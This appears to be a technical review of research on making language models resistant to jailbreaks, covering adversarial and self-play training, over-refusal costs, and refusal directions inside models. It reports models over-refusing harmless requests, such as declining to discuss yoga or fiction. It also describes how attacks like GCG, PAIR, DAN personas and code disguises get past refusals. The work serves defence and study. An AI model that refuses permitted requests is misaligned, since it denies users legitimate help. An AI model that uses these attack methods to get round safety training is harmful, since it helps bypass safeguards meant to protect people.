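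The search finds altered requests that the model can still learn from after its loss on the plain ones is low. Suppose the model has to choose between $h$ and $r$, and its log-odds of refusing are 8 on the plain request but −2 on the worst version that the inner loop finds. An SFT term on the refusal then has a gradient of 0.0003 on the refusal's logit for the plain request and 0.88 for the altered version, about 2,600 times as much.

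Adversarial training works better when the attacks are updated as the model changes. *MixAT* (2025) compares two versions of one method on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers generated attacks against the current model throughout training, at least one of a set of test attacks succeeded on 25% of requests, compared with 52.5% when they generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model.

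### What the methods perturb

The early methods are now mainly of historical interest. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024, perturbed text by running GCG during training. Training a model with 7 billion parameters this way took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. *MixAT* reports that GCG never succeeded against the resulting model, but persuasive paraphrases worked on 65% of requests. The model answered only 34% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 99% before training.

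Continuous adversarial training (CAT), also from 2024, moves the embeddings of the prompt's tokens along the gradient. This takes much less compute than searching over text, but most of the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations in the hidden layers, and refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes a refusal-linked feature from those activations.

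If distinct texts count as data and everything else counts as the objective, R2D2 adds data, while CAT, LAT and ReFAT change the objective. Researchers are still refining the search while keeping the training text the same. For example, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a new variant of CAT from theory and applies it to the usual HarmBench requests and ordinary conversations.

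The MixAT method combines text and embeddings. It paraphrases a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. These are attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests for Llama 3 8B, with the share of XSTest prompts answered in the last column:

| Training | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
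| Paraphrases only | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48% |
| Both, in separate batches | 25% | 20% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Perturbations around paraphrases | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 40% |

Training on paraphrases protected the model against PAIR, which also rewords requests, but not against GCG. Training on embedding perturbations protected it against GCG but not PAIR. The last two rows use the same kinds of paraphrase and perturbation, yet PAIR succeeded on ten requests when training used them separately and on only one when the perturbation started from the paraphrase. The sample is small, but it suggests that a better search can make training on the same text more protective.

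### An ablation that separates the two causes

Hu and colleagues call their method distributional adversarial training (DAT). For each of HarmBench's 100 training requests, a diffusion language model writes 1,000 prompts likely to precede a harmful answer. The 16 that work best on the target model go into the training set, and the CAT inner loop then perturbs their embeddings. Hu's team also trained Llama 3 8B with each half of the method alone, and tested all the models on 100 requests from another benchmark:

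| Attack | Untreated | CAT only | Diffusion prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Plain request, sampled 1,000 times | 33% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| New diffusion-written prompts | 98% | 88% | 23% | 32% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 88% | 88% | 36% |

In the bottom row, which pools the attacks, each half of the method achieves little alone and the combination achieves a lot. The interaction $I$ defined earlier is 88 + 88 − 100 − 36, or 40 points. For each attack separately, $I$ is negative, between −11 and −31 points, because the two halves partly duplicate each other. The 40 points arise only from pooling, which counts a request as broken if any attack works on it, so a model with one weakness left scores almost as badly as a model with several. CAT alone leaves the model open to rewritten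 prompts, the diffusion prompts alone leave it open to Best-of-N, and only the full method protects against both.

This is better evidence for two separate causes than for a mysterious joint effect. CAT stopped the altered spellings of Best-of-N without a single misspelled training example, so a developer can close some gaps in the data by changing the objective. Perturbing embeddings did little against prompts that express the request in quite different words, and for those the model needed new text. (Adding CAT to the diffusion prompts seems to have made that attack slightly more successful, but with 100 requests the nine-point difference could be chance.)

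The ablation has two defects. Its first column shows a model with no further training, rather than one trained on the original requests without perturbations, so the CAT column combines the effect of the perturbations with the effect of training on those requests. And on Llama, the CAT run used twice the learning rate and batch size of the DAT run and gave less weight to preserving ordinary behavior. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the Llama result, because the settings matched more closely on Qwen2.5 14B, where the main difference was 20 search steps for CAT and 40 for DAT, and at least one attack still succeeded on 93% of requests after CAT and 18% after DAT.

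#### More prompts, and better ones

With the method otherwise unchanged, raising the number of different diffusion prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of new diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%. Compliance with XSTest stayed near 40%, so the model did not get safer just by refusing more. This supports the view that susceptibility depends on the data, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the main results list a 32% success rate for a model apparently trained with the same 16-prompt recipe.

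The quality of the training prompts mattered even more than their number. The protection was much weaker when Hu's team trained on prompts that worked badly as attacks. Training on 16 of these prompts per request left the attack success rate at 61%, compared with 54% for a single effective one. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to accompany harmful answers.

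A simpler explanation is that the model had little to learn from the bad prompts, because they failed to draw a harmful answer even from the undefended model. Hu's team chose the prompts by their effect on the target model, not by how natural they were. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing natural and unnatural prompts that are equally effective.

### Whether the gains hold up

The same diffusion model generated both the training prompts and the prompts in the strongest test attack, so the test requests were new but their style was familiar. The drop from 98% to 32% therefore shows that the protection extends to new topics, but it is weaker evidence that the protection extends to new kinds of wording. Hu and colleagues used past-tense and translated requests to motivate the method but did not include either among these attacks. In the tests by Chen's team described earlier,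 the method helped considerably with translations but only slightly with requests written as code.

An outside team has since attacked the released models. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found at least one working attack for 47% of requests on Llama and 44% on Qwen, compared with 36% and 18% in the original tests. Nearly all the deterioration came from PAIR:

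| Attack on DAT models | Llama, original tests | Llama, retest | Qwen, original tests | Qwen, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8% | 38% | 0% | 35% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 32% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| At least one attack | 36% | 47% | 18% | 44% |

The new team's version of PAIR was stronger in general, succeeding on 70% of requests on untreated Llama, compared with 30% for Hu's version. Much of the gain therefore survives, but the near-immunity to an attacker who adapts does not. Llama models trained with other methods did far worse in the retest, where at least one attack succeeded on 96% of requests for LAT and 98% for circuit breaking. MixAT also did worse when another team tested it. Its variant with added GCG examples had a combined attack success rate of 15% on Llama in its developers' tests and 77% in Hu's, which used other requests and included the diffusion attack.

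In the retest, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also sampled 100,000 replies to harmful requests from each DAT model, and over 99% were the same sentence. Training had made Qwen's stock refusal more likely but made refusals worded differently less likely, by 33 to 46 nats per token. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It mostly broke off or repeated itself, and in a minority of cases it complied.

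A plausible reason is that the loss includes the term $\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x')$, which can fall without limit, and Hu's team had removed the threshold that would have stopped training from lowering it further. NPO was designed to avoid this defect. More varied prompts can't correct it, because the loss still trains the model toward one refusal from the first token and doesn't specify what should follow a different opening.

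#### Learning from the model's own replies under attack

Akhondzadeh's team changed the outer loop to address this. The model writes a reply $y$ to an attacked prompt $\tilde x$, and a frozen copy, the teacher, reads the same reply after the plain request $x$. At each token, training reduces

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big],$$

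where $\pi_0$ is the teacher. If the model has begun to comply, the teacher's predictions can point back towards a refusal at exactly that place. This resembles training on recovery examples, except that the harmful openings come from the current model.

Let $w$ be an opening, $\rho_\theta$ the probability that the attacked model goes on to refuse, and $\rho_0$ the same probability for the teacher. If $K(w)$ is the KL divergence between their complete continuations, Pinsker's inequality gives

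$$|\rho_\theta(\tilde x,w)-\rho_0(x,w)|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}.$$

If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and $K$ is 0.08, the model is guaranteed to recover at least 70% of the time. Over a 100-token continuation, this value of $K$ allows an average divergence of only 0.0008 nats per token. The loss used in practice is also an approximation, so the bound explains the method's aim better than its results.

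The method lowered the combined attack success rate to 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. It started from the same 100 harmful requests as DAT, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the method's training pool also contained fresh attacks of every kind used in the evaluation, including PAIR, found through about 228,000 attempts per round. A fair comparison would train with DAT's loss on the same pool or leave PAIR out of training for both methods.

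### Self-play: an attacker that learns

In self-play safety training, a language model learns to generate attacks while the defender learns to resist them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let one model play both roles and prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every prompt. Suppose a reward model gives harmful replies a negative score and plain refusals a score of zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. At equilibrium, the attacker also can't lower that score by switching prompts, so no prompt can produce a negative average score.

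The theorem is only as good as the reward model's scores, and real training needn't reach equilibrium. The experiments are more useful here, because they compare a learning attacker with a fixed set of attacks under the same kind of reward. These are results for Qwen2.5 14B, where the SFT term trains on the original model's replies to harmless prompts:

| Training | ASR: WildJailbreak | ASR: DAN personas | ASR: HarmBench attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered |
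|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks, SFT term | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, SFT term | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Changing only the source of the attacks lowered the WildJailbreak rate by 24 points, or by 13 when the SFT term was included. That term restored the quality in ordinary conversation that reinforcement learning had damaged, but it made the model somewhat less safe. Self-play also trained on about 50% more samples, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data. Against attackers that adapt after training, the benefit depended on the attack. PAIR's success rate fell from 22% to 11%, but a multi-turn attack still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

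In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the training pipeline held fixed. They hardened one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from an attacker that had learned by trial and error, without jailbreak templates to imitate, and another copy on prompts written by PAIR. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the harmfulness score of the answers fell by 43.2% for the first copy and 28.6% for the second. The learned attacker's prompts helped most against methods unlike PAIR. This is good evidence that the data matters, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the first copy became slightly more vulnerable to translated requests on one benchmark.

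#### Keeping the attacker varied

A learning attacker improves coverage only if it keeps finding different attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used one tactic. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. But co-training doesn't guarantee variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models together, and their attacker also settled on a narrow set of framings. They suggest this is why DAN personas still worked on their defender about a quarter of the time. Two techniques for making the attacker's word choice less predictable did not solve the problem, since an attacker can vary its words without varying its strategy.

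Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a stronger 14-billion-parameter one lowered the defender's WildJailbreak rate from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the defender also answered fewer disguised harmless requests (88.8%, down from 95.6%). In a rare ablation with three random seeds per version, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the objective and the attacks separately. Combining the rewards by a plain weighted sum, without normalising each one first, raised the WildJailbreak rate from 21.8% to 30.4%. Starting with an untrained attacker raised it to 32.1%. The standard deviations in the two altered versions were 15 and 17 points, so the results are too noisy to rank the two changes or show clearly that either one matters.

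OpenAI has used self-play at far greater scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. An attacker trained against a single defender often repeated one strategy, so they trained it against many. In a controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust, and did so faster, than defenders trained against frozen attackers, even when a frozen attacker could query the defender and refine its attempts.

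They then added the attacker's prompts to the training of GPT-5.6. They trained on the weaker half of the attacks and held out the stronger half, along with whole datasets and all coding tasks, to test generalisation. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks. In a separate exercise, a new search by the same attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time.

These are the best results on whether such gains extend to unseen situations, but they mostly concern prompt injection, in which text from a web page or another untrusted source is used to hijack a model's task. The model should ignore the injected instruction and finish its task, and checking whether it did so is often easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. Wallace and colleagues say they trained their attacker less on jailbreaks of the kind discussed here.

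### The cost in over-refusal

Nearly all the methods that search around harmful prompts make models refuse more harmless prompts. The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that models answered. The untreated Llama 3 8B scores from 66% to 98% across studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT, original tests | Llama 3 8B | 66% | 46% |
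| DAT, retest | Llama 3 8B | 80% | 42% |
| Perturbations around paraphrases | Llama 3 8B | 98% | 40% |
| Distillation from own replies | Llama 3 8B | 80% | 44% |
| Distillation from own replies | Qwen2.5 14B | 84% | 31% |
| Self-play, one model | Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 95% |
| Co-training, 14B attacker | Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 94% |

In Hu's ablation, CAT alone lowered compliance to 46%, and adding the diffusion prompts did not lower it further. The diffusion prompts alone left it at 54%. By this measure, the new data therefore added robustness to CAT without further reducing compliance, and the inner loop accounts for most of the drop.

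The self-play and co-training models in the last two rows still answered harmless requests, probably because their developers trained them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and rewarded useful answers. Markasserithodi and colleagues instead balanced their harmful prompts with ordinary instructions. Their model refused none of 100 new ordinary instructions, but a test on those alone would have missed that it answered only 44% of XSTest and 8% of the prompts about harmless violence in games and fiction. Their attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings, and the defender seems to have learned to refuse requests framed as fiction.

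Lookalikes in the data don't fully solve the problem, however. They made up half the harmless prompts for the distilled Llama model, which still lost almost half its compliance. The difference between the rows also doesn't show that self-play leaves compliance intact, since nobody has tested all these models on the same attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains separate attacker and defender models with partly different goals. In a comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which reuses published scores, its defender had a WildJailbreak rate of 8.5%, against 21.2% for their own, but it answered 81% of XSTest.

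Akhondzadeh and colleagues directly measured how much the harmless data matter. After one round of training on Llama, the distilled model answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts when its training data included harmless conversations and 0% without them. The model trained with an SFT loss answered 40.4% with them and 1.2% without. Both losses therefore led to almost total refusal when the harmless conversations were left out. When they were included, the loss may have affected how many prompts the model still answered, but the two models were not equally robust after one round. After three rounds, the SFT model resisted every attack on its training requests and answered 3.6% of XSTest prompts.

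## What refusal looks like inside the model

Researchers can look for the cause of a jailbreak in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If the cause is poor coverage in the training data, a disguised harmful request should produce activations like those of a harmless one, because the model fails to detect the harm. If the cause is the training objective, the activations should show that the model detected the harm but answered anyway.

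This test only partly separates the two explanations. A model could learn from pretraining text to recognise harm in almost any wording, but learn from its safety data to refuse only plain requests. It would then recognise the harm in a persona prompt and still comply, because of a gap in the safety data. Failure to recognise harm is therefore fair evidence of poor data coverage, but if the model recognises the harm and complies, the result is consistent with either explanation.

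### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open-weight chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}\big].$$

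The researchers took candidate directions at the template tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions while changing little else, and called it the refusal direction.

Suppose each token had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). Adding it moves the activations of a typical harmless instruction to the harmful average, and removing it sets the first activation to zero for every prompt.

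In the real models, removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction appeared both in models trained with preference optimisation and in models aligned by fine-tuning alone, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of loss.

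Arditi and colleagues found that optimised jailbreak suffixes weaken the same refusal direction, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports this effect for other adversarial prompts. That paper's defence, which is similar to latent adversarial training, trains a model to refuse even when the direction is missing.

But refusal does not depend entirely on one direction. With the direction permanently removed, Llama 2 7B answered 79.9% of HarmBench requests harmfully with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Something else in the model could still produce safe replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which a cone of directions could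 control refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The harmful instructions in Arditi's comparison were also the ones the models refused, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying a model's mistakes: harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. (This is a third Zhao, with no part in the work on DPO or RePULSe.)

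When a model complied with a harmful instruction, its activations at the instruction's last token were close to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they were closer to those for harmless instructions the model accepted. The model seems to detect harm first, then determine whether to refuse or comply while processing the template tokens. Deleting those tokens made models refuse less, which fits the finding that inserting the assistant's marker in the middle of a harmful reply restores refusal.

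The two positions give two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between them is about 0.1 in Llama 2, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. To check that the directions do different things, they followed each instruction with a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless instruction, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No".

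The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only produced refusals would not favor an agreeable word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a way of refusing. For a harmful instruction, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", so the direction seems to promote refusing words regardless of the question. When a reader raised this problem in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that the direction may produce refusing words rather than a genuine decision to decline.

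Jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2. The detector classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2 had therefore represented most of these prompts as harmful internally, even though it complied with them.

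Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal harmfulness signal. A model can therefore still recognize that an instruction is harmful without refusing it, as it would if it had learned recognition and refusal from different text. This makes the persuasion result weak evidence against the data view.

### Which disguises hide the harm

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Under DAN personas, the harmfulness signal stayed high and the refusal signal fell. PAIR's rewritten requests lowered the harmfulness signal instead. Requests disguised as code lowered both signals and produced activations much like those of harmless prompts.

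The team then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The harmfulness signal was now strong for personas and PAIR, and moderate for code. This shows that the models could recognise harmful text once they were writing it, but not necessarily that they had understood the request.

The PAIR result also shows a weakness in the measurements, since a strong refusal signal at that layer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. In Chua and colleagues' own results, the successful PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction, despite their conclusion that successful attacks suppress it.

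*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it covers. But the prompts that lowered it most, distractors and poems, were not the most successful attacks. The researchers confirmed their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it caused refusals. Zhao's team found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction does this, so the earlier signal may have been a mixture of the two.

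Forced openings do not stop the model from recognising harm. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor that read the harm signal inside Qwen2.5 1.5B caught every harmful prompt under this attack, with no false alarms. Role play also seems to act after recognition. Work summarised in *SpecCloak* (2026) found that role play weakens the step from recognising harm to refusing, and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) identifies internal computations that researchers can alter to change whether the model complies.

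| Attack | Is harm still recognised? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DAN personas | Yes | Chua and colleagues |
| Persuasion | In 75% of successful attacks on Qwen2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Forced opening | Yes, in one small model | *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* |
| PAIR | Not in the prompt, but during the reply | Chua and colleagues |
| Request disguised as code | Not in the prompt, and only moderately during the reply | Chua and colleagues |

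This matches Wei's two categories fairly well. With personas and forced openings, which are Wei's examples of competing objectives, the harm is still recognisable, while code works as if the model doesn't treat requests in that form as harmful. PAIR fits neither category.

### A loss that links refusal to recognition

If a model recognises harm but still complies, a loss that ties refusal to recognition should help. Chua and colleagues designed such a loss and compared it with plain SFT on the same training corpus, which makes this one of the better tests of the objective's effect.

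Let $p_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the cosines between a prompt's activations and the two directions, each measured at its own token position. For a harmful prompt, the new term is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\mathrm{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is zero only when both signals reach the margin $m$. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises either signal for being above zero. The team applied the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the reply and kept an SFT term on refusals. PAP is an attack that uses persuasion, and DeepInception uses layered fiction.

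| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | Code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new loss | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
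| Qwen2.5 7B, new loss | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

The new loss matched or beat SFT on nearly every attack and caused far less over-refusal. Some of the difference in over-refusal may come from a KL term on harmless replies, which the SFT run lacked. The two losses did about equally well on PAIR, so the training examples probably account for most of the gain on that attack.

Requests disguised as code were the hardest attack to stop. The new loss cut their success rate by only 6 to 8 points from the original models' rates, whereas SFT made both models more vulnerable to them. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss has almost no gradient when a prompt's activations are at right angles to the two directions, as they are for code, but this can't be the reason, because a cosine changes fastest at a right angle. A likelier explanation is that the training set contained few or no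 requests disguised as code, so the loss rarely or never applied to them. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when computing the directions, which would be a change to the data.

### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

In reasoning models, researchers can follow the refusal signal over hundreds of tokens before the answer begins. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a token's activations how likely the model is to refuse. In models with poor safety scores, the estimate rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the estimate for well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which end the reasoning and lead into the answer.

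The plateau that the team describes as an intention to refuse may instead reflect the probe detecting harmful content. The probe's training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so detecting harm would be enough to score highly. If so, the cliff resembles the split Zhao's team found, in which the model registers harm over the content and makes the refusal decision at the template tokens.

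Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. They acknowledge that such edits can disrupt other abilities and that a model may compensate for a missing component. Their ablation tests used only harmful requests, so it's unknown from these tests whether the edited models refused harmless ones more often.

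The cliff looks like a case of recognised harm losing to another goal. But Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, whose developers also used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, had little or no cliff, so that kind of reward doesn't produce one by itself. More safety data can also repair it. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on WildJailbreak, using either the full set of about 40,000 examples or the 700 with the largest drop:

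| Training examples | JailbreakBench ASR: 8B | JailbreakBench ASR: 7B | WildJailbreak ASR: 8B | WildJailbreak ASR: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 700 selected | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

So few examples could hardly teach a model to recognise every kind of harm, but they might teach it to act on what it already recognises. The results don't include a comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell how much the selection mattered.

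### Refusal circuits under three training methods

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the training method changes how a model produces refusals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: SFT, SFT on responses that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO.

The training data differed between methods, although the paper describes it as fixed, with only the objective changing. Both SFT versions used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. The reasoning version added explanations written by GPT-4o, so it used the same kind of loss on different text. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the team built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. Comparing the two SFT versions therefore tests the effect of the data, while comparing either with ORPO changes both the data and the loss.

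| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
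| Gemma 2 9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rates throughout, though not always by a clear margin. On Llama, the low rate may be partly due to lost ability. The ORPO model scored 28.5% on 200 four-choice knowledge questions and the SFT model scored 35.5%, where guessing would score 25%.

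Adding reasoning to the SFT responses lowered Gemma's StrongREJECT rate by 23 points and almost eliminated its over-refusal, but it made little difference to Llama or Qwen on WildJailbreak.

#### Finding the components that matter

A refusal circuit is the set of components that together produce a refusal. To find it, Nguyen and colleagues ran each model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with the one from a matching harmless prompt, and measured

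$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}},$$

where $L$ is the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. If $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 1 after the replacement, then $\Delta$ is 0.5, so the component supplies about half of the difference. A negative value means that the component was working against refusal.

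In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from one attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, it came from an MLP (+0.90), a block that processes each token separately, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over many components, while SFT with reasoning produced an uneven circuit dominated by MLPs. Qwen relied on MLPs under all three methods. Under ORPO, for example, its strongest attention head had an effect of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for an MLP.

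In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning changed the training text but not the loss, so this result suggests that the content of the responses affected the refusal direction more than the switch from SFT to ORPO did. Nguyen and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the training objective shapes refusal.

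#### Which attacks each model resists

StrongREJECT includes direct requests and six kinds of attack. Four reframe the request (a forced opening, a DAN persona, role play and an encyclopedia article) and two encode it. Nguyen and colleagues tested 60 prompts of each kind:

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Role play 65%, forced opening 56.7%, other attacks about 20–30% | Framing attacks about 10–17% | Nearly all blocked |
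| Gemma 2 9B | Framing attacks about 50–60% | Forced opening and encyclopedia about 20%, most others blocked | All blocked |
| Qwen3 8B | Framing attacks mostly blocked, encodings less so | Same pattern | Same pattern, with 18.3% for one encoding |

With 60 prompts, the 18.3% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 30%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Nguyen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

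They suggest that circuits built on attention heads are sensitive to wording and so are vulnerable to reframing, while Qwen's MLPs leave it open to encodings. Results from the untrained models suggest a simpler explanation for Qwen. Before any of this training, both encodings succeeded more than 70% of the time on Qwen, so the other five kinds of prompt must have averaged less than 19%. Qwen therefore already resisted reframing before it had the new circuits, so they can't be the reason it does. They also describe the Qwen model they started with as a reasoning model with a thinking mode, which suggests that its developer had already given it some safety training.

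Gemma doesn't fit the explanation well either. SFT and ORPO both spread refusal evenly across its components, yet framing attacks worked on about half the requests after SFT and on none after ORPO.

### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a theoretical account of how a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. It treats a jailbreak as a continuous change to a prompt's embeddings. A refusal-escape direction is a small change that moves the model towards answering without changing its estimate of how harmful the request is.

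Let $Y$ be a direction in the final activations that separates answering from refusing, and let $J(X)$ contain the derivatives of those activations with respect to the input $X$. Let $\mathcal{U}(X)$ be the set of input changes that affect the model's reading of the harm. The escape direction is

$$R_Y(X)=P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^\perp}\big(J(X)^{*}Y\big),$$

which is the input change that most affects the decision, minus the part that also affects the reading of harm. As an illustration, suppose the perceived harm depends only on $x_1$, and the decision depends on $2x_1+0.5x_2$. The escape direction is $(0,\,0.5)$. Changing $x_2$ by 10 moves the decision by 5 and leaves the perceived harm unchanged.

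Chen and colleagues prove that every escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. One of these, the terminal source, is the part of the final decision that the perceived harm cannot influence. They show that this contribution, and those from the normalisation layers and residual connections, are either zero throughout a region of harmful inputs or nonzero almost everywhere in it. The attention and MLP blocks would have to cancel any nonzero contributions exactly while still supporting helpful answers, which creates a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. In experiments, successful jailbreaks shifted the model mostly in line with the terminal source.

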